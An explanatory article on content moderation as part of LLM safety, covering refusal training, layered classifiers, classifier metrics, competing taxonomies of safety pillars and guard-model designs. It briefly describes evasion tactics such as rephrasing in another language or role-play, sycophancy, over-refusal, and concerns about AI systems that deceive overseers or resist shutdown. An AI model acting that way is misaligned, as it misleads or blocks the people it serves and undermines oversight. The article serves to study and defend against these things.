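# Content moderation as a pillar of LLM safety: how it overlaps with alignment, fairness, privacy and robustness

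## What are alignment and content moderation in a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are chatbots that run on such models. A program that can explain chemistry or repair software can also help someone make a poison or write malware, and LLM safety is the work of preventing harms like these. Researchers, standards bodies and companies usually divide that work into parts, often called pillars. Their lists differ but commonly include alignment, fairness, privacy, robustness and content moderation.

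Alignment means training a model so that its own behaviour follows intended values and rules. Content moderation means checking a model's inputs and outputs against a policy and acting on the result. According to *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), alignment trains the model to reject unsafe prompts, while moderation uses filters to block unsafe prompts and responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides safeguards in nearly the same way. Some are "baked into the model parameters", the numbers that training adjusts, and others monitor and control the system while people use it. Alignment changes the model, whereas moderation is done by the system around it. The same report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

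Two products can have similar alignment but different content moderation. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers (models that assign content to a category, such as safe or unsafe), which keep it from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic measured the alignment of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5's to be similar because both came from the same round of training.

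Some writers use "content moderation" more broadly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, include both safeguards inside the model and separate filters, because company policy sets the targets of both. Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and democracy, also includes both, along with restrictions on use. The broad sense is sensible for outsiders, who can see only that they got no answer, but the narrower sense is better for working out what each mechanism contributes. The broad sense does reflect the fact that safeguards inside the model and separate filters usually start from the same safety policy, which is the company's written rules on which content it allows, restricts or forbids.

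### How a model learns to refuse

A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines to do what a prompt asks, and developers have to train this behavior in. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model is poor at conversation. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that it may well follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which is the same next-word training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. Some of these dialogues can contain a harmful request and a reply that declines it. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two candidate answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred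 kind more likely. In a variant, a second AI model compares the answers, usually against written principles. If the graders consistently prefer a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse that request and possibly similar ones.

Human approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and one known side effect is sycophancy, where the model panders to the user. Trained behaviour also does not always carry over to new situations. Some researchers have found, for example, that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

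Developers have also changed what they train models to do. Older models learned either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether the policy allowed the prompt. That works for openly malicious requests but not for ambiguous ones, such as a biology question that a student and a poisoner might both ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a replacement called "safe-completions", which trains the model to be as helpful as the policy permits and judges the safety of the answer instead of classifying the user's intent as good or bad. The model may then explain a principle but leave out the working details. In a second change, OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, learn the safety policies directly and reason about how they apply. Part of the motive is to limit over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of harmless requests.

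### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that secretly encrypts every file on a neighbour's laptop. The request passes through roughly five steps, though companies arrange them differently. Only the third step comes from alignment training.

The first is the prompt, which includes the user's message, a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), and perhaps uploaded files, stored memories or web pages. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the safety checks cover all of it. A user can therefore trigger a block with content they never typed, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

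The next step is the input check, in which a classifier labels the prompt. Anthropic compares this to a spam filter labeling email. Some classifiers are small and need little compute. Others are guard models, which are language models that classify another model's prompts or responses. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the check in the UK government's chatbot as another call to a language model, with a set of rules to apply.

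A system that flags the laptop request can respond in ways other than blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt when a user seems to want malware, so that the model answers more carefully. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the response altogether. With Fable 5, it usually passes a blocked request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user about the switch.

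If the input check lets the request through, the model responds. Because of its training, it will probably decline, or explain in general terms how file encryption works and decline the rest. No outside filter takes part in this step. To test the model's response alone, OpenAI switched off the system-level safeguards for the disallowed-content evaluations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and checked whether the model's underlying behaviour was good enough.

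An output check runs after the model has answered or while it is still writing. It is meant to catch harmful answers to harmless-looking prompts, as well as cases where the model sometimes complies when it should have refused. The checker may read the answer alone or together with the prompt, a choice that Wu and colleagues make explicit in their definitions. The prompt matters because an answer such as "yes, twice that amount would do it" is unobjectionable until one sees the question. On Fable 5, a block can arrive after part of the answer is already on the screen. In its voice product, GPT-Live, OpenAI can interrupt the model's speech, play a safety message or end the conversation.

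Careful checking takes time, and users dislike waiting. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out anything that might concern these subjects, then having a slower reasoning model examine only that content. Sometimes the slower model runs in the background while the user reads, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if the model finds a problem. In some launches up to that time, safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power.

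The last step may come long after the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged conversations together with the surrounding exchange and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer investigation or ban the account, and users can appeal. The company notifies the police if a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and looks for problems that show only across many of them. For example, two hundred variations of a question about encrypting files from one account are harder to explain as a joke or a student's curiosity than a single question. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules.

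Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The layers are not fully separate, because a decision by the moderation system can change how the model itself responds. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### How this differs from moderating a social network

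The term "content moderation" comes from platforms such as Facebook, where it means dealing with what users post. European law still defines it that way, and Article 3 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, refers to illegal or rule-breaking material "provided by recipients of the service". A user's prompt fits that description, but the chatbot's reply does not, at least on a plain reading, because the company's own system wrote it. About half of what a chatbot company moderates is therefore its own product. Unlike a social network, the company can respond to offending text by retraining the model that produced it.

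An exchange with a chatbot is also private. Demotion, one of the measures the Act lists, makes a post harder to find, so it would be meaningless for a reply with one reader. Privacy also makes mistakes in a chatbot's moderation hard to see from outside. On a platform, other users can see a bad post and report it, and researchers can study what the platform leaves up. To observe chatbot refusals, Dai and colleagues had to build an auditing system that regularly sends models encyclopedia text on 421 social issues and records which passages they decline to repeat.

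Chatbot moderation also has to be faster than social media moderation. A social network can leave a doubtful post online while a person reviews it, or take it down and restore it later. A chatbot's user expects an answer within moments, and services with millions of users cannot have a person review each exchange, so software decides what to allow when the response is generated. People still do much of the work before and after that. They label the examples used to train classifiers, often as contract or gig workers who are repeatedly exposed to disturbing material, and they review flagged accounts.

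### Counting a classifier's mistakes

That software errs in two directions. It can miss content that breaks the policy, and it can flag content that does not. Take 100 messages, of which 10 violate the policy, and a classifier that flags 12:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of violating content that the classifier catches: 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or about 4.4%. Precision is the share of flagged content that really violates the policy: 8 of 12, or about 67%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 by taking their harmonic mean:

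F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier can't easily score well by doing well on only one. A classifier that flagged all 100 messages would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but the F1 score is only 0.18. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 90 of the 100 messages.

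Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the same classifier receives 10,000 messages, of which only 10 violate the policy. If its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it catches 8 violations and wrongly flags about 444 harmless messages, so precision falls from 67% to under 2%. Real traffic is probably closer to this example than to the earlier one with 100 messages. This is one reason to follow a fast, high-recall classifier with a slower, more accurate one.

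Companies' published figures do not always match any of these measures. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless. That figure is the share of all sessions that were flagged. Calculating the false positive rate would also require knowing how many of those sessions were harmless, and the figure does not measure recall.

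### Fairness, privacy and robustness

The other common pillars are fairness, privacy and robustness. Fairness means that a system does not treat people or groups differently without justification. Privacy means that personal information in training data or conversations is protected from unwanted collection, use and disclosure. Robustness means that a system keeps working as intended when its inputs change or someone tries to make it fail.

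Fairness and privacy are aims, alignment training and moderation are methods, and robustness is a property that an aligned model or a guard model can have or lack. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists fairness and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A method can serve an aim and damage it at the same time. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a stranger's home address protects that person's privacy, but it has to read the user's conversation to do so.

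## How is LLM safety divided into pillars, and where does moderation sit?

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA wrote in *AEGIS* that LLM safety includes alignment, security, fairness, robustness, privacy protection, interpretability, control and accountability. They said that content moderation intersects with all of these pillars "by definition", but then added that it intersects with alignment only "indirectly".

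Whether the claim holds depends on how the paper defines moderation. Under its definition, moderation should ensure that the content people create, share and use when they interact with an LLM "adheres to standards, laws and ethical guidelines". Fairness and privacy follow from this, because many countries have laws against discrimination and laws on personal data, and lawful content has to respect both. The paper's safety policy has one category for hatred based on race, religion, disability and similar traits, and another that forbids statements that breach European, Californian or Chinese privacy law. Security follows in part, because laws against malware apply to what a model writes, but security also includes keeping intruders out of a company's servers, which content rules can't do.

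The argument does not extend to robustness. A moderation system should withstand tricks and odd phrasing, but the definition does not require it. A keyword filter that anyone can beat by misspelling a word is still moderation, even if it is bad moderation. Interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a model produced a given answer, is even less closely tied to moderation, since a company can moderate every message with a classifier whose decisions nobody can explain. Control and accountability depend mostly on what surrounds the filter, such as who can switch the model off and who answers complaints.

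The claim holds if "intersects" means only that one pillar is of some use to the other, but in that sense nearly any other pair on the list also intersects.

It is odd that the paper links alignment to moderation only "indirectly". By the paper's own definition, alignment should have the closest link of the eight, because developers train models to refuse so that the output keeps to standards, laws and ethical guidelines. "Indirectly" makes sense only if it means that a filter leaves the model unchanged. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues describe alignment and moderation as the two usual approaches to building a safe system, and they add their moderation data to a model's alignment training. Alignment is therefore a part of safety in one passage and a tool for achieving it in another, a problem that other lists share.

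### Other ways of dividing safety

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, group risks mainly by their source. Their four areas are value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse, and the risks of AI that acts autonomously. Value misalignment covers social bias, privacy, toxicity, and ethics and morality, so neither fairness nor privacy is a separate pillar. They also mention an earlier survey whose three pillars are trustworthy AI, responsible AI and safe AI.

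*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups safety problems by the part of the technology in which they arise. It puts toxicity, bias and data privacy under data, and puts guardrails, the checks around a model, under prompts, along with the attacks they are meant to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, review more than 800 papers and instead divide safety by the stages of a model's life, from data collection to commercial use. They point out that private or toxic material can enter with the data and persist in the model's parameters, so a single privacy problem belongs to several stages. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation*, divide safety into three parts: content safety, security and ethical consideration. They put both privacy and resistance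 to attack under security.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) matches these to the concerns of financial supervisors. NIST (2023) still publishes version 1.0 of the framework but notes that a revision is in progress. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, adds 12 risks specific to systems that generate content. The web page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* summarizes these risks.

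A benchmark has to divide safety more definitely than a survey does, because every part needs a score. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) built *aiXamine*, a platform with more than 40 tests, ran it on over 50 models and reported eight scores for each model.

| Division | Main parts | Sorted by | Nearest place for moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Alignment, security, fairness, robustness, privacy protection, interpretability, control, accountability | No single principle | Outside the list, crossing all of it |
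| Shi and colleagues | Value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse, autonomous AI risks | Source of danger | Defences against attack; guardrails at deployment |
| Chua and colleagues | Data, model, prompt, alignment, scale | Part of the technology | Guardrails, under prompt safety |
| Wang and colleagues | Data preparation, pretraining, post-training, deployment, commercial use | Stage in the model's life | Defences at deployment |
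| Peng and colleagues | Content safety, security, ethical consideration | Subject of concern | Content safety |
| NIST, framework 1.0 | Safety; privacy; fairness; validity with reliability; security with resilience; accountability with transparency; explainability with interpretability | Quality of the system | None by name |
| NIST, Generative AI Profile | 12 risks, including violent or hateful content, obscene content, data privacy, harmful bias and information security | Risk | The two content risks |
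| Deniz and colleagues | Adversarial robustness, code security, fairness and bias, hallucination, privacy, robustness to unfamiliar data, over-refusal, safety alignment | What the tests measure | The tools that test safety alignment |

Privacy's placement varies more than that of any other topic in the table. It has its own entry in four of the eight divisions. In the others, it is classed as a kind of misalignment, a kind of security, a problem split between data and model, or a risk at every stage. Some of the overlap between pillars therefore results from how each author defined them.

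### Four places for moderation

None of these eight makes content moderation a top-level pillar, though informal lists often place it alongside fairness and privacy. Chua and colleagues come closest, because they put prompt safety at the same level as alignment, and guardrails make up half of prompt safety. A separate pillar is attractive for practical reasons, since moderation has its own policies, tools and staff, and somebody has to be in charge of them.

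Other sources link moderation to one class of harm. Peng and colleagues use "content safety" to cover toxic language, illegal activity, incitement to violence and material unfit for children, and they treat datasets of such content as a basis for improving moderation. The Generative AI Profile similarly lists hateful and obscene content separately from data privacy and harmful bias.

Classifying moderation under "harmful content" leaves out much of what real moderation policies cover. The risk taxonomy in *AEGIS* has categories for privacy and for illegal weapons, including biological and chemical ones. Its annotators could also add their own categories, which included malware, misinformation and copyright. The taxonomy touches on seven of NIST's 12 risks, or eight if hatred of a group counts as harmful bias. It leaves out confabulation (confidently stating made-up information), environmental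 impacts, how people and AI work together, and the supply chain.

Another view, taken by Wu and colleagues, is that moderation is a second method alongside alignment. This fits the engineering well and allows fairness and privacy to be goals that either method might serve. But the aiXamine benchmark makes the two methods harder to separate, because its safety alignment tests rely on moderation tools such as Llama Guard, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective API. A typical test sends a model harmful prompts, and a judge decides whether the replies are acceptable. Many of the judges are themselves language models, and Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that the limitations of these judges can introduce biases or blind spots into the results.

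The fourth option is to put moderation beneath the other pillars, as the layer that enforces them. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to evaluate and improve properties that a guardrail might enforce, such as fairness and privacy. This option is probably the most useful of the four, because a company can write a rule about almost anything into its safety policy. But a filter that reads one exchange at a time can enforce only what is visible in that exchange. In one aiXamine fairness test, models predict people's salary levels from data about their work and background, and the test measures how strongly the predictions are associated with personal attributes. A model could repeatedly predict low salaries for women without any single answer breaking a content rule. Because the unfairness is in the pattern of answers, the remedy has to come from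 training or from someone who compares many of them.

### Aims, properties and methods

These lists are hard to compare because they mix different kinds of thing. Some items are aims, which people value for their own sake or for the sake of whoever would otherwise suffer. Others are properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and others are methods, which are things developers do. The items named in *AEGIS*, with moderation added, sort roughly like this:

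| Item | Kind | What one would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Aim | Does the system treat people or groups differently without good reason? |
| Privacy | Aim | Does personal information reach people who should not have it? |
| Accountability | Aim | Does someone answer for mistakes? |
| Robustness | Property | Does the system still work when inputs change or someone attacks it? |
| Security | Property | Can intruders get at the model, its data or its servers? |
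| Interpretability | Property | Can people work out why the model gave an answer? |
| Alignment | Method | Did training change the model's behaviour as intended? |
| Control | Method | Can people limit, correct or stop the system? |
| Content moderation | Method | Do the checks catch what the policy forbids and pass the rest? |

NIST's seven characteristics are more uniform. Safety, fairness, privacy and accountability are aims, though safety is broad enough to include most of the others. Validity, reliability, security, resilience, transparency, explainability and interpretability are properties. Most of the 12 generative AI risks are failures to meet an aim. For example, the "data privacy" risk is the loss of privacy. The exceptions are the supply chain and the arrangement between people and AI, which are possible sources of harm.

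Most of the survey categories fall outside the three kinds. In Shi and colleagues' scheme, misalignment, misuse and autonomy are sources of harm, and only robustness is a property. Wang and colleagues list stages. Chua and colleagues list one method, alignment, alongside components such as data and prompts. In Peng and colleagues' three-part scheme, content safety and ethical consideration are aims, and security is a property.

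The benchmark's categories are the most mixed of all. Fairness and privacy are aims, while code security and the two robustness scores are properties. Hallucination, the benchmark's word for confabulation, is a fault, and over-refusal is a mistake that both training and filters can cause. "Safety alignment" is named after a method but measures a result. The categories can also conflict, because a model that replies "I don't know" passes the hallucination tests but fails the over-refusal tests.

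Overlap raises different questions depending on the kinds of pillar involved. Fairness and privacy are both aims, so when they conflict, for example because an audit for discrimination needs data on people's ethnicity, someone has to decide which matters more. Moderation is a tool, so when it harms privacy, an engineer may be able to find a less intrusive one. For moderation and alignment, the question is how to divide the work between them. Robustness is worth having only in a system that is already good, since a biased classifier that resists manipulation is still biased.

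There are fair objections to the scheme. People use "alignment" for a result as well as for the training that produces it, and an auditor who measures fairness treats it as a property of the system. A company that uses its list only to assign work to teams doesn't need the items to be of one kind. Mixing kinds becomes a problem when someone argues from such a list, as *AEGIS* does, that one item intersects with the rest by definition.

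### Who claims a request for a home address?

If a user types a private person's full name and asks where she lives, nearly every pillar applies to the request, and each leads to a different check.

Privacy concerns whether her address reaches someone who has no right to it, and how the model got it. The model might have memorised the address from its training data or found it on the web. It might also infer roughly where she lives. Peng and colleagues cite research in which models inferred people's location and income from ordinary Reddit posts. The aiXamine benchmark uses 560 queries to test whether a model gives out or withholds personal information. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 did badly on these queries, especially when its system prompt contained no privacy policy.

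An alignment researcher would check whether the model declines the request with every filter off, and whether it still helps with a harmless version, such as a request for the address of the woman's shop.

A moderator compares the text with a written rule. In the policy of Ghosh and colleagues, the privacy category covers any request for personal information, such as an address or phone number, so a classifier that follows it would flag the prompt before the model answered. Read literally, the same rule also covers any message that mentions a name. Another line of the policy concerns only information that is not publicly available, so it is unclear how to treat an address in a public register. The harassment category might also apply to the prompt, because it covers content that makes harassment more likely, though annotators are told to choose as few categories as possible.

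Robustness testers would repeat the request in another language, as part of a story, or split across several messages. Fairness testers would change the name and check whether the system protects people with unfamiliar names as well as those with common ones. Security staff would try to extract the address from a connected customer database. Accountability matters when the woman learns what happened and tries to find someone at the company who will deal with it.

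Of these, only alignment training and moderation act on the request itself. Privacy is the reason for the refusal, and robustness is how reliable the refusal is. A company that reported the refusal as a success for privacy, alignment and moderation would be counting one event three times.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

Social networks and online games had safety departments long before ChatGPT and other LLM chatbots appeared. These departments, usually called "trust and safety", deal with abuse, fraud and the protection of children, and moderation is central to their work. Many people from that field think AI companies are relearning its lessons. Vykhrest (2025), who has worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that many problems in AI safety closely parallel ones that trust-and-safety staff spent two decades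 working on.

The best part of this case is its detail. Early moderation teams often ignored cultural context and so removed both too much and too little, until the large platforms brought in regional specialists. Companies also took years to set up a shared database for recognising terrorist material. Vykhrest writes that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than designing for it. An AI company that tests its chatbot mainly with technical experts is likely to miss what the platforms missed.

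In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, call the content policies of LLMs "paper-thin". They count just over three pages in the use policy for Meta's chatbot, compared with roughly 80 pages of community standards for its social networks. OpenAI's guidelines, they note, are just over 1,000 words long. They want users to be able to object to false or harmful output, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. The stakes may also be higher than they were for social networks, because the US law that generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts probably does not cover what a company's own model writes.

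Page counts are weak evidence, because a use policy tells customers what they may not do, and a company can put many more rules into the model's training. Carozza and Nossel also belong to the kind of institution they recommend. But their main point still holds, since a ban on "disinformation" needs as much interpretation for a chatbot as for a social network, and a three-page policy has little room for it.

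Some researchers of catastrophic risk object for a different reason, that the shared word hides a different problem. They worry about systems that pursue their own goals, deceive the people in charge of them or resist being switched off. Moderation deals with text that someone should not write or read, but such a system might do great damage without producing any. A filter can even make matters worse by hiding bad output from users while the tendency behind it remains in the model. Vykhrest concedes part of this, accepting that alignment, interpretability and autonomous systems raise new technical problems.

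These researchers partly caused the confusion themselves. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, traces the term "AI safety" to about 2015. It says that people worried about human extinction adopted the term to make their concern respectable, and broadened it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later popularised "existential safety" to reverse this broadening, while others moved to "alignment". A researcher recently told the essay's author that they did "just" alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

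The essay's main concern is political. Racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. The author argues that this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to dismiss all of AI safety as "wokeness", including fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Official lists of pillars have come under similar pressure. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. Some organisations have switched to the word "security", including the British institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. That word is also problematic because Shi and colleagues use it for defence against hacking and data breaches and expressly distinguish it from safety. The US institute now files its AI work under another name, and NIST's *Super intelligence*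 (2017) is the landing page for its AI research, testing and standards.

Trust-and-safety staff have the stronger argument about most of what goes wrong in an ordinary chatbot conversation, but their argument is weaker for systems that act for long periods without a user. Researchers of catastrophic risk can't leave moderation to another department, because one of the catastrophes they fear is a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The classifiers that Anthropic runs in front of Claude Fable 5 to block such help are content moderation. The more useful boundary is therefore between misuse, where a person wants something harmful from the model, and harm that the system causes by its own actions. Shi and colleagues draw this boundary when they separate misuse from autonomous AI risks.

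Using "alignment" to mean both avoiding harmful content and being honest with operators can mislead people. aiXamine's "safety alignment" score is based on prompts about subjects such as criminal planning, sexual content and toxic language. A customer who wanted to know whether a model would deceive its operators could be reassured by a high score, although the score has almost no bearing on that question.

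## How does a written policy become a moderation decision?

To turn a ban on "harassment" into decisions about particular messages, a company has to list its categories of harm, write a rule for each, collect examples, and train or choose a classifier. It then has to set the score at which the system flags a message and decide what happens to flagged messages. Every step involves judgement, including the ones that look purely technical.

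### Categories and rules

The list of categories is called the risk taxonomy. To make theirs, Ghosh and colleagues compared the taxonomies of OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Meta's Llama Guard, and kept the categories that overlapped. They then separated some that Llama Guard had merged, such as violence and hate, or sexual content in general and sexual content about minors. They concede that broad categories may be easier for a classifier to predict, but customers need the distinctions. For example, a company that must report child abuse to the authorities can't act on a flag that might only mean pornography. Their taxonomy has 13 main categories and nine rarer ones.

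Each category then needs a rule, and much of the work of writing it goes into handling borderline cases, where harmless content closely resembles the forbidden kind. A rule against promoting violence has to allow crime novels, history lessons and news reports.

Moderation policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. About four-fifths of Meta's policy is detail on how to apply it.

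They also tested the effect of the extra words by labelling 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and asking general-purpose AI models to moderate the same posts. Some prompts contained only short definitions of the categories. Others added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules with their exceptions, or both. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. A very short policy, like the three-page one that Carozza and Nossel criticise, may therefore lead to too much blocking rather than too little if a model has to apply it unaided.

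### Labelled examples

Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from a public dataset, used the language model Mistral to generate answers, and had 12 annotators label the conversations. They had collected 26,541 examples when they wrote the paper, with at least three annotations for each. In one conversation, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, and the model's answer remarks that this might be a joke before suggesting methods. The annotators labelled that conversation as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. They labelled each conversation as a whole, so a label does not show whether the question or the answer was the problem.

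Agreement between annotators was about 74%, although they worked from the same guidelines and a quality team audited 10–15% of the samples. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, but some conversations are ambiguous. The taxonomy has a "Needs Caution" label for these, which the annotators used 3,461 times. It lets whoever runs the system decide later whether to block or allow doubtful content.

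Whether "Needs Caution" counts as safe or unsafe has a large effect on test scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same conversations, counting the label as unsafe for one and safe for the other. They tested both on their own data, a dataset from OpenAI, and ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot.

| Test set | F1, doubtful counted as unsafe | F1, doubtful counted as safe | AUPRC, doubtful counted as unsafe | AUPRC, doubtful counted as safe |
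|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues' own | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI's | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

The stricter version's F1 score is nine points higher on the first test set and nine points lower on the second. The two versions have almost the same AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which measures how well a model ranks violating content above harmless content across all possible cut-offs. They are therefore about equally good at telling which messages are worse, and differ mainly in where they draw the line. A version gets a higher F1 score when its line is closer to the one drawn by the people who labelled the test. A buyer who compares guard models by F1 alone may be choosing a stricter or looser policy without knowing it.

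### Three designs for the classifier

The oldest of the three designs in common use is a classifier trained on labels. OpenAI's Moderation API works this way. Staff collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels. The trained classifier is then used to classify new messages. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is not given the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

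These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and the design is still in use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. But a new policy requires new labels and another round of training, and policy changes can affect a lot of content. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women. After one policy change, 10,000 of the posts had a different risk label, although their text was the same.

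Their remedy is to keep the models fixed and store the policy in a library of past decisions. For each new post, a model extracts the main claim and the risky phrases. The system then finds the most similar posts in the library and counts the label of each one that is similar enough as a vote. When the policy changes, staff relabel the past decisions instead of retraining the models. Relabeling still takes work, but moderators can do it without engineers.

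*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) still trains a classifier but automates the labelling. Language models write test prompts from a written policy, then produce answers that obey it and answers that break it. A panel of models scores each answer from 1 to 5 for compliance, and a small classifier learns to predict the average score. The classifier runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that read the policy each time. The method suits rules that rarely change, such as a ban on adult material in an app for children under 13. However, the labels reflect the judging models' interpretation of the policy.

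Llama Guard, which Meta published in December 2023, introduced a second design, which puts the taxonomy in the guard model's prompt. Meta started from a general language model with seven billion parameters and trained it on labelled conversations. The prompt lists the categories, with guidelines, followed by the conversation to judge. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. It can draw on what the general model had already learned to recognise dangers that were not in its moderation training. In principle, a developer can also edit the list without retraining the model, though Majumdar and colleagues found that a later version, Llama Guard 4, adapted poorly to Bluesky's policy.

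The third design is a reasoning model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. It takes a policy and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. The policy need not concern safety. A gaming forum could write one about posts that discuss cheating, and a shopping site one about fake reviews.

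The model is a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the product.

A developer can read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged something, which a score alone doesn't show. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy. The reasoning is useful for finding a badly worded rule but is weak evidence in a dispute with a user.

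*LPG* (2026), one of several successors that appeared that year, describes a guard model that has to identify which numbered items of a policy a message violates, within a strict time limit. The model writes down what the user seems to want before consulting the policy, so that a role-play or a hypothetical is less likely to disguise the request.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a model from the bank Capital One that predicts how hard each policy is to apply to a message and reasons only about the hard ones. They compared it with other models on five public safety tests and on policies kept out of its training. The table gives some of the results.

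| Model | Average F1, all tests | F1, policies kept out of AdaGuard's training | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8b | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 0.905 | 0.867 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 0.900 | 0.866 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 0.820 | 0.777 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4, 26b (a general-purpose model) | 0.903 | 0.888 | 3.9 |
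| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 0.893 | 0.866 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning about every policy | 0.897 | 0.882 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning about hard policies | 0.903 | 0.882 | 7.5 |

The models that accept a policy at run time beat Llama Guard 3 by a wide margin. The value of long reasoning is much less clear. gpt-oss-safeguard took about a minute per example at its highest reasoning setting and did worse than at its lowest. AdaGuard scored only a point or two lower without reasoning and took about a third of the time. Google's Gemma 4, which is not a specialised guard model, did as well as either. For many companies, the best reason to use reasoning may be that it explains the decision, rather than that it improves accuracy.

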